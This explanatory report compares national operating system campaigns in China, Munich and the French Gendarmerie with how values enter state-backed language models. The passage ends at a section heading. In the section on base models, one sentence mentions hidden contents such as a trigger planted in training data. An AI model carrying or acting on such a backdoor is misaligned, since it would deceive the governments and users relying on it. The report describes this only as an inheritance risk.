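# National Operating System Campaigns and the Values of National AI Models

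## How software dependence works and where a model's values come from

An operating system is the software that runs a computer or phone, and all the device's other programs depend on it. Since the 1990s most personal computers have run one company's system, Microsoft Windows, and governments from Beijing to Munich have tried to replace it with a domestic system or an open one, whose code anyone may read and change. In 2004 Venezuela gave its public agencies two years to switch. In April 2026 France announced a plan to move 2.5 million civil servants' machines from Windows to its own version of Linux, the best-known open system. Many governments now also back national models, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that a developer builds or adapts with state support to serve one country. Supporters have much the same hopes for these models as for national operating systems,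 chiefly independence from a foreign supplier, but they also expect a national model to carry the country's own values.

When a country replaces a foreign system with its own, the product's name changes. What the new product's makers started from and what everyone else keeps using determine whether the dependence or the values change too.

### Switching costs and network effects

In 1998, the US government and a group of states brought an antitrust case against Microsoft. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in that case describe an operating system as software that allocates a computer's resources, such as processor time and memory, and gives other programs connection points called application programming interfaces, or APIs. To put text on the screen, for example, a program calls a block of code already in the operating system, so the programmer doesn't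 have to write code to draw the letters. Other operating systems lack the blocks that a Windows program calls, so somebody first has to "port" the program, or adapt it to the other system's interfaces, which is slow and expensive.

A user who leaves therefore has to find new programs, convert old files and learn a different way of working. Economists call these switching costs. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces them to investments in one seller's product that a customer would have to repeat for another's. A ministry has made such investments thousands of times, in trained staff and document templates.

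The other force is the network effect, a product's gain in usefulness as more people use it or write software for it. Some of the gain is direct, since colleagues on the same system can easily swap files, but the court gave more weight to an indirect gain. Writing a program costs a great deal and copying it costs almost nothing, so developers write first for the system with the most users, and their programs then attract more users. *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006), a part of the court's findings published by the US Department of Justice, puts the number of Windows programs at over 70,000. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars courting developers for a rival, OS/2 Warp, which at its peak ran about 2,500 programs and held 10% of the market. Developers could see that the system would do well if enough others wrote for it, but few wanted to go first, and in 1996 IBM stopped trying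 to win them over.

The result is lock-in, where switching costs so much that users stay even when they would prefer something else. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) distinguishes the lock-in of a single customer from the lock-in of a whole market. A government can cover a customer's switching costs by paying for retraining and file conversion, but it cannot remove a network effect this way, because the obstacle is what everyone else uses. Some economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that network effects matter much in general. Klemperer says this is probably a minority view.

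### A worked example

Suppose that each user judges a system by a simple sum:

usefulness = quality + b × share of users

Here b is the number of points a system would gain if everybody used it. If b is 10 and a foreign system has 90% of users and a domestic one 10%, the foreign system gets 9 points from its share and the domestic system gets 1, so the domestic system needs a quality lead of more than 8 points to win over even one user. If users are evenly split, each system gets 5 points and any quality lead is enough. In general, the lead has to exceed b times the gap between the two shares.

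If the domestic system is better by 3 points, a user who switches alone still drops from 9 points to 4. If everyone switched together, each would have 13. Persuasion fails even though every user knows the domestic system is better, because each does better by staying as long as the others stay. A mandate changes the shares directly. Once it has pushed the domestic share past 35%, the gap in shares is under 30 percentage points, the lead needed is under 3 points, and the remaining users gain by switching voluntarily. The government could then repeal the rule and the domestic system would keep growing.

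If a domestic system is 2 points worse than its rival, a mandate that lifts its share above 60% will still lead the market to settle on it. A narrow mandate, however, may achieve very little. If the public administration runs 5% of a country's machines and converts them all, the domestic share rises from 10% to 15% and the lead needed falls only from 8 points to 7, because the citizens and firms that send documents to those offices have not switched. Switching costs of 2 points per user would raise the lead needed to 10 points at the 90/10 split and to 2 points even at 50/50.

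Formal models give roughly the same result. *Government Policies Supporting Open Source Software for the Mass Market* (Comino and Manenti, 2005) compares three policies: a mandate for public agencies, schools and universities, an information campaign, and a subsidy. In its model, some consumers have never heard of the open-source alternative, so information can help. The subsidy always lowers social welfare. With network effects added, a mandate or a campaign may raise welfare if it helps the market tip towards one standard. The abstract of a working paper on the same policies, *Open Source vs Closed Source Software*, states that strong network effects call for "drastic" measures and that a mandate can be good or bad for society.

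The small sum leaves out the incumbent's ability to respond by cutting prices. In *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2003) modelled competition between Linux, which is free, and Windows, whose owner sets its price with the future in mind. Each system becomes more valuable as it accumulates users and less valuable as its rival does. In the model, if Windows starts ahead, it stays ahead however fast Linux improves, because Microsoft gives up some current profit to protect its future share. This result can fail if each copy of Windows costs Microsoft something to supply, or if Microsoft ignores the future entirely. The paper also recounts a leaked 2002 message in which Microsoft's head of sales told managers never to lose to Linux. If a government or other big customer was wavering, a reserve of money would cover deep price cuts or even free copies. In a later version,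 Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006) say their analysis questions or qualifies common claims, including the belief that government commitments to open source raise social welfare.

The domestic system could also compete by shrinking b. If it could run the foreign system's programs, its small share would hardly matter; with b at 2, the lead needed at 90/10 is only 1.6 points. The court thought this close to impossible for Windows, because Microsoft kept adding interfaces faster than a rival could copy them, and IBM had tried and failed. It saw more promise in programs that run inside a web browser and so depend less on the operating system, though in 1999 it expected that to take years. b is also smaller for servers, the machines that run websites and office networks, because they need a much narrower range of programs than desktops do. According to Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, Linux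 took 30% of new server licences in 2000, against 38% for Microsoft, when Linux had hardly any presence on personal computers.

### Where values enter a language model

Dependence on a language model raises questions about values as well as about supply and switching, because people ask it things that have no purely factual answer. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "What is the current immigration rate?", which calls for a fact, with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which calls for a judgment. It defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. This definition describes the model's output and does not assume that the model has convictions. Developers and operators can shape that output at several stages.

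In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model begins as a very large set of random numbers, its weights, which are adjusted until the model predicts the next piece of text well across trillions of words. The model becomes likely to write whatever those texts take for granted about family, religion or the police. Developers can filter the text or give some of it more weight, but Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* that this is hard at such a scale, and that all later training works on a model whose behaviour pretraining has already shaped. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence of this lasting influence, as differences that came from pretraining text survived identical later training. That text was about AI systems, so the result applies to national values only by analogy.

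Most developers skip this stage and start from a base model, an existing model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers, run them and modify them. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), an adapted model inherits the base model's knowledge, its way of splitting text into units, its cultural defaults and spread of opinions, its licence terms, and hidden contents, such as a trigger that someone planted in the training data. Renaming the adapted model changes none of these, but outsiders can measure each of them at least in part.

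Post-training then shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and what it prefers. It usually starts with people writing example answers to sample questions, and training makes the model more likely to answer in that way. If the examples on immigration are mostly sympathetic, the model's answers will tend to be as well. Next, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those they picked. Bhatia and colleagues attribute most of a model's expressed values to the examples. In the usual preference data, the two answers take nearly the same positions, so the model learns little about values from the comparison. Preference training can change the model's values when the answers do differ. It also combines many raters' judgments into one signal, and Sencar and colleagues note that this can erase real disagreement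 among them.

The order of these steps matters to anyone who adapts a model that has already been through them. In the small open models that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, further training on balanced examples could cancel an earlier leaning, while a common form of preference training on equally balanced data left it mostly in place. Some leanings may be too deeply ingrained for either method to change. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes trying less resource-intensive remedies first and labels a value "pre-train locked" if none of them moves it far enough. The remaining option is continued pretraining, in which the model trains further on next-word prediction, using text that developers select for the purpose.

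Good training examples are expensive, so developers often have another model write them. Liu and colleagues found that this teacher model's value preferences passed to the student models trained on its examples, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A ministry official could therefore read all of the material and find nothing to object to.

The last two stages do not change the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, for example to treat a disputed region as part of the country. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks or replaces it before the user sees it. Both are cheap, and the operator can change them in an afternoon. Neither is included when someone downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere, so the same model can answer differently on two websites.

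### What a government controls

How much of this a government controls depends on whether it hosts a model (runs someone else's weights, unchanged, on its own machines), adapts one, or trains one from scratch.

| Where values enter | Hosts | Adapts | Trains from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | No control | Only the text it adds | Yes, as far as anyone can sift that much text |
| Base model | Chooses which one | Chooses which one | Has none |
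| Post-training examples | No control | Those it adds; earlier ones may leave traces | Yes |
| Preference judgments | No control | Those it adds; earlier ones may leave traces | Yes |
| Answers from another model | No control | Can refuse new ones | Can refuse them |
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A government that rents access to a model on a foreign company's servers has less control than the "Hosts" column shows, because the company can add its own instructions and filters.

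People who write about national models disagree over how much adapting an open model is worth. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, accepts that only training from scratch gives control over every part of the process, including values, but warns that the cost may be prohibitive. It argues that adapting an open model is far cheaper and still leaves the government in full control of the adapted weights and their use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on one family of adapted models, goes further and argues that sovereignty now depends on the skill to change a model deeply, and no longer on the money to train one from scratch. It places little value on hosting a model unchanged or fine-tuning it lightly. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) counts any model built or adapted under national oversight as sovereign. The project it describes added Welsh to a base model that did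 not support the language.

These positions are easier to reconcile with *Inherited Weights* than they look. Full control of the weights prevents anyone abroad from switching the model off or altering it, but the owner can have that control without knowing what is already in them. Training from scratch removes the inherited weights, but a country with little text in its own language will probably still add foreign text to the pretraining data, and may be tempted to use a foreign model's answers in post-training.

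### Four meanings of "national values"

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers train on, has promoted sovereign AI as a way to codify "your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes the line and objects that such language can be used to excuse an extractive trade in data labour as cultural preservation. A simpler problem is that the line conflates several things that a model can have separately.

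Knowledge of local customs, such as what guests bring to a wedding or how long a family mourns, is the easiest to supply because it is factual, so training on more local text should help. But a model can describe a country's mourning customs accurately and still give a bereaved user advice in the style of American self-help books.

A model's answers to value questions are tested for value alignment with a population, meaning how closely they match the answers of a sampled group of people on topics such as divorce or obedience to parents. People within a country disagree on such questions, so a model that always gives the majority's answer misrepresents everyone else.

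A model's treatment of politically sensitive subjects shows in what it refuses to discuss, what it leaves out and whose wording it repeats. That treatment may follow the government's position where citizens disagree with it, and a filter can impose it without changing the model's weights.

Finally, authority concerns who gets to decide, which no questionnaire given to a model can reveal. Sencar and colleagues had seven scholars spend about a year writing and judging answers in keeping with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They state explicitly that they aimed to apply a framework drawn up by senior experts, not to reproduce the range of opinion among Muslims, so a poor match with a survey would not count as a failure. Conversely, a foreign company could tune its model until it matched a country's survey answers almost exactly, then retune it the following year without asking anyone there.

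## Case history: China's attempts to replace Windows and Android

China has been trying to replace Windows since 1999, longer than any other country. For the first fifteen years the campaign hardly reached beyond government offices, and it often failed inside them. In the 2020s state bodies began switching in large numbers, but the public's computers mostly stayed on Windows. On phones, by contrast, a private company, Huawei, wrote its own operating system after US sanctions cut it off from Google. That system now runs on more than a fifth of new phones sold in China.

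### Red Flag Linux

The Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, released Red Flag Linux in August 1999. It was a packaged version of the open-source Linux operating system, adapted for Chinese users, and its internal structure closely resembled that of Red Hat, an American version. In January 2000, during a dispute with Microsoft, the government ordered ministries to replace Windows 2000 with Red Flag. The academy set up a company to sell Red Flag, and a state investment fund became the company's second-largest shareholder.

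The company behind Red Flag Linux never took in more than 10 million yuan a year (about $1.6 million), the South China Morning Post reported in 2014, and it relied on subsidies to stay open. On 10 February 2014 it ended all its employment contracts and closed. The direct cause was that the academy's institute had not paid a subsidy of 40 million yuan, equal to at least four years' revenue. The institute blamed mismanagement and an unfinished project. The company declared bankruptcy in June, but new versions of Red Flag Linux appeared years later.

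In the same year, the institute estimated that all domestic operating systems together held under 1% of the mainland market. A government software engineer who had used Red Flag for a time compared it to cycling on a ring road: "politically correct, even cool sometimes, but quite exhausting - and always lonely".

### Kylin and its borrowed core

The military had its own project. In 2001 the National University of Defense Technology began work on Kylin under a state research programme meant to free China from foreign technology. Its developers wanted a secure system for servers that would follow international standards. In early 2006 a military news site praised Kylin as the first system without a Linux kernel to pass an international Linux compatibility test. (The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware.)

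That April a Chinese student in Australia, writing as "Dancefire", compared Kylin's kernel with that of FreeBSD, a free operating system with American origins, and found them 99.45% similar. One of Kylin's developers confirmed at a conference later that year that the kernel came from FreeBSD. FreeBSD's licence lets anyone reuse its code, but the finding was embarrassing because Kylin had been presented as independently developed. By 2010 the developers had moved Kylin to the Linux kernel. China Standard Software, a state-owned company, and the university then launched a version called NeoKylin for government, defence and energy. Another branch, Ubuntu Kylin, followed in 2013. The government developed it with Canonical, the British company behind the Ubuntu distribution.

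### Why the early systems failed

The lack of applications did the most visible damage. NeoKylin could not run Tencent QQ, then China's most popular messaging service, with more than 200 million users. Few developers wrote programs for domestic systems, and few hardware makers wrote drivers, the programs that let a system control a device, so users could not be sure that a printer or camera would work. According to the South China Morning Post, even the command room of the Beijing Aerospace Flight Control Centre still ran Windows XP, because the space programme needed reliable software. The same indirect network effect defeated IBM's OS/2, which, unlike the Chinese systems, had reached 10% of its market.

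Having few users also weakened the security case for switching. Officials feared backdoors in foreign software, but Liu Qing, an information security expert in Shanghai, pointed out that a new system usually contains more bugs than an old one, and that those bugs may remain for years if few people use it. Hardly anybody was looking for security holes in Red Flag, while companies all over the world were looking for them in Windows.

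Lax copyright enforcement worked against the government's own system, because piracy took away the one advantage a free system should have had, its price. In the previous section's calculation, where b is 10 and the shares are 90% and 10%, suppose a Windows licence costs a user the equivalent of 3 points. A free domestic system then needs a quality lead of just over 5 points instead of 8. If the user can get a pirated copy for nothing, the required lead goes back to 8. Each pirated copy in use also adds to Windows' share, which gives developers more reason to write for Windows, and Microsoft gains a user it may be able to charge later.

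A dispute in Nanchang shows how hard it was to replace Windows. In late 2008 the city told internet cafés with pirated Windows to buy genuine copies or install Red Flag, which came with a support contract costing 5,000 yuan per café. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that cafés with genuine Windows had to switch as well. A Red Flag spokesperson denied this and said the notice concerned the cafés' servers. Customers' machines ran games that needed Windows, so even a crackdown on piracy would mostly have led cafés to buy Windows licences.

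By 2014, four domestic desktop systems, Red Flag, NeoKylin, Ubuntu Kylin and Deepin, were also competing with each other for the same small group of users, and the Academy of Sciences was backing another system for phones. Because the desktop systems all used Linux, a program written for one could often run on another after some work. But each vendor still had to test programs, press hardware makers for drivers and issue security patches, with only its own share of a market below 1% to support the work. A Beijing analyst at the research firm IDC attributed Red Flag's end partly to the rise of rivals, along with weak brand awareness and a lack of sustained investment.

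Outside procurement, there was little demand for Chinese operating systems. In September 2015 Dell reported that 42% of the PCs it sold in China ran NeoKylin, but that figure counted what was installed at the time of sale. Seven years later TechSpot put Windows at 85% of the Chinese market and macOS at just over 6%, with every Linux distribution well below 1%. Many of Dell's buyers had probably chosen the cheaper machine and installed Windows themselves, with or without a license.

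### A Windows edition for the Chinese government

The government also tried options besides Linux. In 2014 it barred public agencies and state-owned companies from installing Windows 8, without giving a reason, and offered them domestic systems through its procurement catalogue. Two years later it tried a compromise, in which Microsoft and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group founded a joint venture, C&M Information Technologies (CMIT), to make a version of Windows 10 that met the government's security requirements. CMIT added security features developed in China and disabled some of the original functions.

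Few governments could have got this compromise from Microsoft. *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report* (Thévenet, O'Riordan et al., 2023), a survey of China's policy for a European Commission programme, concludes that the country's commercial weight made American companies adapt their products, which settled many of the security worries that might otherwise have pushed the administration towards open source. The compromise gave the state some say over the product, but Microsoft still owned the code and supplied the updates.

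In 2026, the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies to uninstall this edition of Windows several months before its planned retirement in February 2027, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources cited data security but gave no details, and Microsoft said it knew of no security incident affecting the product. Antipov (2026) names the replacements as Kylin and UOS, a newer domestic distribution, in the Russian security news report *Без Edge, без Cortana, без доверия властей*.

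### What changed after 2019

In late 2019 Beijing ordered state offices to replace foreign computers and software by 2022. Earlier orders had been issued during disputes and lapsed when the disputes ended, but this one grew into a lasting purchasing programme, called *xinchuang*, that spread from party and government offices to finance, energy and transport. The programme puts domestic origin ahead of open code. Thévenet and colleagues found no formal rule in 2023 on the use of open-source software in public administrations.

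UOS, which the company UnionTech released in January 2020, was a product of this programme. UnionTech built it on Deepin, and Deepin in turn is built on Debian, a distribution that volunteers around the world maintain. Debian is therefore UOS's upstream, the project from which it takes its core and its updates. (Both UOS and Kylin also depend on the international group that maintains the Linux kernel.)

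Domestic chips made the mandate harder to evade. UOS runs on processors from several Chinese designers, including Zhaoxin, Loongson and Sunway. Zhaoxin's chips can also run Windows, but Microsoft makes no version for Loongson's or Sunway's. An office that had bought a Dell with NeoKylin could install Windows in an afternoon, but an office with a Loongson machine can't, and its software vendors know that.

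The number of serious vendors also shrank. China Standard Software and Tianjin Kylin, the two companies that sold versions of Kylin, combined to form Kylin Software, which left Kylin and UOS as the main desktop choices for the state. In 2022 Kylin Software and its partners opened development to outsiders through openKylin, which The Wire China described as an attempt to gather state-backed and private companies, individual developers and research institutions in one "root community". These contributors were meant to build up the range of software and support that Windows already had. Liu Dingding, a technology analyst in Beijing, doubted at the time that they would succeed, because he thought an application ecosystem would be even harder to build than an operating system able to challenge Windows.

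Much of that work has since been done because the state paid for it. A company that wants to sell accounting software to a ministry or a state bank now has good reason to supply a version for Kylin or UOS. By August 2026 the number of software adaptations for domestic systems had passed 5 million, up from under 300,000 in 2019, according to the Phoenix news portal's *7年增长16倍！国产操作系统适配软件突破500万* (凤凰网, 2026). The report attributes the growth first to procurement and second to better porting tools. Moving a program from Windows to Linux could once take more than a month but now usually takes days.

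The total of 5 million counts adaptations rather than applications, as 凤凰网 notes, and one program adapted to several chips and system versions probably counts several times. *中国软件减亏显著 麒麟OS市占率15连冠催生第二增长曲线* (2026), published in September by the Chinese financial site 中财网, gave Kylin alone more than 8.6 million, so the counting rules clearly differ. The kinds of software covered matter more than the total. Office software makes up about 32% of the 5 million, and programs for particular sectors, such as medical imaging and government approvals, make up another 28%. Industrial simulation and large-scale design software still work less well than on Windows.

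Kylin Software made a net profit of 154 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Red Flag's annual revenue never reached a tenth of that amount, though it also had state backing. The difference is that the state now keeps buying the product, whereas it once mainly paid the developer.

### How far the state and the public have moved

Most of the available figures for the state sector are counts, and most come from sources with a commercial interest. A promotional article, 中华网's *2400万套国产操作系统护航黄金周* (2026), reports more than 24 million deployments and downloads of Kylin by September 2026. It lists users including the six largest state-owned banks, airport check-in systems, power-grid control and more than 70% of China Mobile's shops. Many of these systems are servers and single-purpose terminals. A check-in kiosk needs only one program, so the network effect that protects Windows on office computers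 hardly applies.

Around 2019, the trade press credited Kylin and NeoKylin with 90% of the government sector. This most likely meant 90% of the domestic systems that the government bought. If it had meant 90% of all government computers, Beijing would have had little reason to order a mass replacement that same year, or to still be removing Windows 10 from state bodies in 2026. The 2026 order is better, though rough, evidence that the state had made substantial progress by then but had missed its 2022 target by at least four years.

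The 2022 figure of 85% for Windows is the best guide to the public's PCs, and the Kylin count gives no reason to think that Windows has since lost its lead. If China has 300 million PCs, 24 million copies of Kylin would be 8% of them even if every copy were on a desktop in daily use. So far, the mandate has worked like the narrow mandate in the previous section's example. It converted the offices it covered, but most people outside them had no new reason to switch.

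### HarmonyOS and the loss of the foreign option

The core of Android, Google's phone operating system, is open-source code that anyone may use. Phone makers need a licence from Google to include its app store, maps and other services, and few people outside China will buy an Android phone without them. In 2014 Huawei, like other Chinese phone makers, used Android because it saved money and kept its phones compatible with other companies' software and hardware. Huawei had no commercial reason to give up Android while it could still use it, whatever the government hoped for.

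In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, and new Huawei phones lost Google's services. Huawei launched HarmonyOS that August. *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, presents the system as proof that Chinese companies can be self-reliant under sanctions. State media have an interest in that story, but the basic sequence of events is right. The sanctions gave a company with its own customers and money a reason to pay for the switch, which fifteen years of subsidies for Red Flag had not done.

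Huawei then made the switch in two steps. The early phone versions of HarmonyOS contained Android's open-source code and ran Android programs, so a buyer gave up very little. This made b small in the previous section's sum. IBM had failed to do the same with Windows programs, but Huawei could download Android's core.

Huawei took the second step in October 2024 with HarmonyOS 5, which had a new kernel, contained no Linux or Android code, and could no longer run Android programs on its own. HarmonyOS already accounted for 17% of China's smartphone sales, so Chinese developers who ignored the new version risked losing existing customers, whereas developers who ignored OS/2 had only given up customers they might never have gained. Sanctions explain the first step better than the second, because Huawei could have kept using Android's open code in China more or less indefinitely. It chose to drop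 that code once it was big enough for developers to follow.

The market-research firm behind Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) tracks each system's share of smartphone sales in mainland China:

| Quarter | HarmonyOS | Android | iOS (Apple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| Q1 2025 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| Q3 2025 | 17% | 69% | 16% |
| Q4 2025 | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Q2 2026 | 24% | 58% | 18% |
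| Q3 2026 | 22% | 60% | 18% |

HarmonyOS's share of sales did not collapse after the break with Android. It slipped to 16% at the end of 2025, when Apple's share jumped, and then climbed past its earlier level in 2026. Much of that rise had causes other than software. A worldwide shortage of memory chips raised phone prices, and Huawei was less exposed than its competitors because it buys more of its components from local suppliers. Several of its models also sold well. HarmonyOS comes on Huawei's phones, so its share depends on how well they sell, even when people buy them for the camera rather than the operating system. Worldwide, its share of sales was 5%.

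These are shares of new sales, and the share of devices in use is much lower. On 24 November 2026 Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers ran HarmonyOS 5 or later. The tracking firm Qimiao had reached a similar estimate a week earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei's native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026). Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026) puts this at 7.8% of the Chinese market, citing an anonymous poster on the social network Weibo. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible because it implies a total of about 1.3 billion devices.

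Huawei has given two figures for HarmonyOS applications. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) reports more than 460,000 "applications and services". In August the company had counted just over 100,000 native apps, meaning apps written for HarmonyOS itself, according to TechNode's *Huawei says HarmonyOS native apps top 100,000* (2026). The native count is the one comparable to other systems' app counts, and it is forty times what OS/2 had at its peak. Liu Dingding, who had doubted openKylin's prospects, told the *Global Times* in November that the 100 million devices reflected a further expansion of the HarmonyOS ecosystem.

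### What the case can show about other countries

China's failures are a better guide for other countries than its successes. The Chinese state could order ministries to delete Windows, fund developers for years and exclude foreign products from its purchasing, but after fifteen years its domestic systems still had under 1% of the market. A government with less power over its offices and companies has no reason to expect better results from releasing a distribution and subsidising its developer.

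The later progress is harder to explain because mandates, domestic chips, the merger of vendors and better porting tools all arrived within a few years of each other. Nobody can say how Kylin would have done without one of them. The chips may have mattered more than the mandates, but it may also be that people only bought the chips because of the mandates.

Scale is the other difficulty. Porting a program costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. A port that costs 1 million yuan works out to 0.01 yuan per device on HarmonyOS, which has 100 million devices. On a national system with 1 million devices, the same port would cost 1 yuan per device, and many developers would not bother. Xia Yubin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told Xinhua that HarmonyOS had opened a path that others could replicate, though Xia may have meant other Chinese software. Huawei spent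 121 billion yuan, about $18 billion, on research and development in the first half of 2026, and it had tens of millions of loyal phone buyers before it began developing HarmonyOS.

A government cannot choose to be sanctioned. It could ban the foreign product, but it would then have to enforce the ban against its own citizens, who may prefer that product and know where to get a copy. The US restrictions applied to a single manufacturer, so Chinese buyers could still get phones from all the others, and most of them still bought Android in the third quarter of 2026.

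## Case history: European public administrations that left Microsoft

The Chinese state had the power to order its own offices to stop using Windows, and for fifteen years even that power achieved little. European administrations started with less. Most were a single city or public service, surrounded by people who kept using Microsoft's products. The city of Munich and the French Gendarmerie, a national police force with military status, make a good comparison because each had moved more than four-fifths of its desktops to Linux by 2014. Munich voted in 2017 to return to Windows, while the Gendarmerie continued with Linux and had it on 97% of its workstations by 2024.

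### Two migrations

In 2003 Microsoft was preparing to end support for Windows NT 4.0, the version on Munich's office computers, and the city council had to choose a successor. A majority chose Linux over Windows XP, the other option in a report the council had commissioned. Under the project, called LiMux, the city would put free software on most desktops and would buy or write business programs that ran in a web browser or on any operating system.

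A review of the legal risk from software patents delayed the work in 2004, and the migration itself began in late 2006. In May 2009 only 1,800 workstations ran Linux, though 12,000 had OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. The city then moved faster, converting 12,600 of 15,500 desktops by 2012 and over 15,000 of about 18,000 by October 2013. It estimated that it had saved €11.7 million.

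The Gendarmerie began with its office software, replacing 20,000 copies of Microsoft Office with OpenOffice in 2004 and finishing all 90,000 the next year. In 2006 it started moving 70,000 workstations to the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird e-mail program. In 2008 it decided to replace Windows itself with GendBuntu, its own adaptation of the Linux distribution Ubuntu. It first put Ubuntu on 5,000 machines, one on each police station's network, mainly so that staff could practise. The large-scale rollout followed in 2011, and by June 2014 the force had converted 65,000 of its 77,000 computers.

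At that point, Linux ran on about 83% of Munich's desktops and 84% of the Gendarmerie's, so coverage did not indicate which project would last. The Gendarmerie then made little progress for four years and reached its 90% target in 2019, three years late.

### What the Gendarmerie did differently

OpenOffice, Firefox and Thunderbird run on both Windows and Linux. A gendarme who switched from Windows to Linux in 2011 had therefore already spent about five years using the programs that filled most of the working day, and only had to learn the new operating system. Munich's council had decided on both changes at once. In practice, the city's move to OpenOffice was also further along than its move to Linux, as the 2009 figures show, so the order of migration explains less than it seems to. But the Gendarmerie finished one change before committing to the next, whereas Munich worked on both for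 years. Munich's staff could easily blame "LiMux" for an OpenOffice problem that would have occurred on Windows too.

Both organisations took advantage of Microsoft's deadlines. If the Gendarmerie had stayed with Windows, it would have had to move from XP to Vista, which looked and worked differently enough that staff would have needed retraining anyway. Only the extra cost of retraining them for Linux instead of Vista therefore counts against the switch. The Gendarmerie estimated that it saved about €2 million a year on software, which is only around €25 per computer. In 2013 it reported that the total cost of owning a desktop had fallen by 40%.

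Central command helped the Gendarmerie at every stage after the decision. The force buys about 10,000 computers a year, around 90% of them without an operating system. Its technical department then installs GendBuntu, so new machines run Linux by default. In Munich, by contrast, an elected council set the policy, and departments with very different work had to follow it.

Munich also updated its system more slowly than the Gendarmerie. LiMux 5.0 came out in November 2014 on Ubuntu 12.04, which had been released 31 months earlier, in April 2012. Its copy of LibreOffice, the successor to OpenOffice, was more than a year old. The Gendarmerie had started moving to the same Ubuntu version in February 2013, ten months after its release, and moved to most later versions about 8 to 13 months after their release. Munich's staff were therefore often working with old software, which is worse at opening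 files from the latest Microsoft Office.

The Gendarmerie probably had an easier job with specialised programs. Its stations do much the same work all over France, so one program rewritten for Linux can serve tens of thousands of computers. A city uses different programs to register births, issue building permits and look after trees, and some have only a few dozen users, which makes porting them harder to justify. Munich's plan to use browser-based programs was sensible, and the American court in the Microsoft case had considered that approach the most promising, but it depended on suppliers rewriting their products. In 2017 the lack of software for Linux was still one of the city's reasons for returning to Windows. The Gendarmerie's target of 90% also allowed it to keep several thousand machines on Windows.

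The Gendarmerie and Munich both had trouble exchanging documents with outsiders, because they could not change the software that others used. The Gendarmerie made OpenDocument, a file format that any software maker may use, its standard nationwide and converted its whole staff in about a year. After that, most files a gendarme opened probably came from a colleague with the same suite. Munich had about a fifth as many workstations, and its departments dealt constantly with firms, residents and other authorities that used Microsoft Office. The city wrote an extension called WollMux to manage letterheads, forms and standard text, but it could not fix how documents from outside displayed.

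### Why Munich went back

In 2014 Munich's new mayor, Dieter Reiter, and his deputy, Josef Schmid, began to talk about returning to Windows, citing lost productivity. Karl-Heinz Schneider, the head of the municipal IT service, disagreed, saying that complaints and faults were no more frequent than in any organisation of that size. He was not neutral either, since he was defending his own service. Stefan Hauf, a spokesman for the city, accepted that staff complained, but attributed most complaints to problems OpenOffice had with other people's files and expected LibreOffice to help.

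Accenture, the consulting firm the city hired to examine its IT, found that the most important problems were organisational. This is the best evidence that Linux itself did not fail, because Accenture owns a company jointly with Microsoft and had no commercial reason to favour Linux. If the problems lay in how the departments and the IT service worked together, a different operating system would not fix them. The council nevertheless voted in November 2017 to put Windows 10 on all its machines by 2020, citing unhappy users and missing software.

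Many supporters of LiMux believe that the real reason for the reversal was political. Microsoft had announced in 2013 that it would move its German headquarters from nearby Unterschleißheim into Munich, and it did so in 2016, a year before the vote. In 2018 the German public broadcaster ARD showed a documentary by the journalists' group Investigate Europe. The film claimed that most city employees were satisfied with LiMux, and council members in it hinted that the reversal was Mayor Reiter's personal project. Reiter denied that he had acted out of gratitude to Microsoft.

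The timing is consistent with this story but is weak evidence for it. Microsoft announced its move before Reiter became mayor, so the move couldn't have been a reward for a decision he had yet to make, though the prospect of a large taxpayer may have made him friendlier. The evidence supports a weaker claim much better, that elected politicians overruled their own IT service and replaced the operating system even though their consultants had mostly found fault with how IT was organised. The complaints were real, but a council that wanted to keep Linux could have addressed them by reorganising its IT and updating its software sooner, which the new leadership had less reason to try because it had not chosen LiMux.

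Later events in Munich also suggest that the make-up of the council mattered. In 2020, with Reiter still mayor, a new coalition of Greens and Social Democrats agreed to prefer open standards and free software wherever technically and financially possible. In October 2024 the city adopted a five-point plan for open source and set up an office to promote it, with €200,000 for short-term posts, enough to pay a handful of people. The city has not revived its plan to run Linux on all its desktop computers.

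Vienna's attempt ended sooner. The city released its own Linux distribution, Wienux, in 2005 and took the public download page offline in 2008. In 2009 it stopped the migration and moved most of its desktops back to Windows.

### From saving money to digital sovereignty

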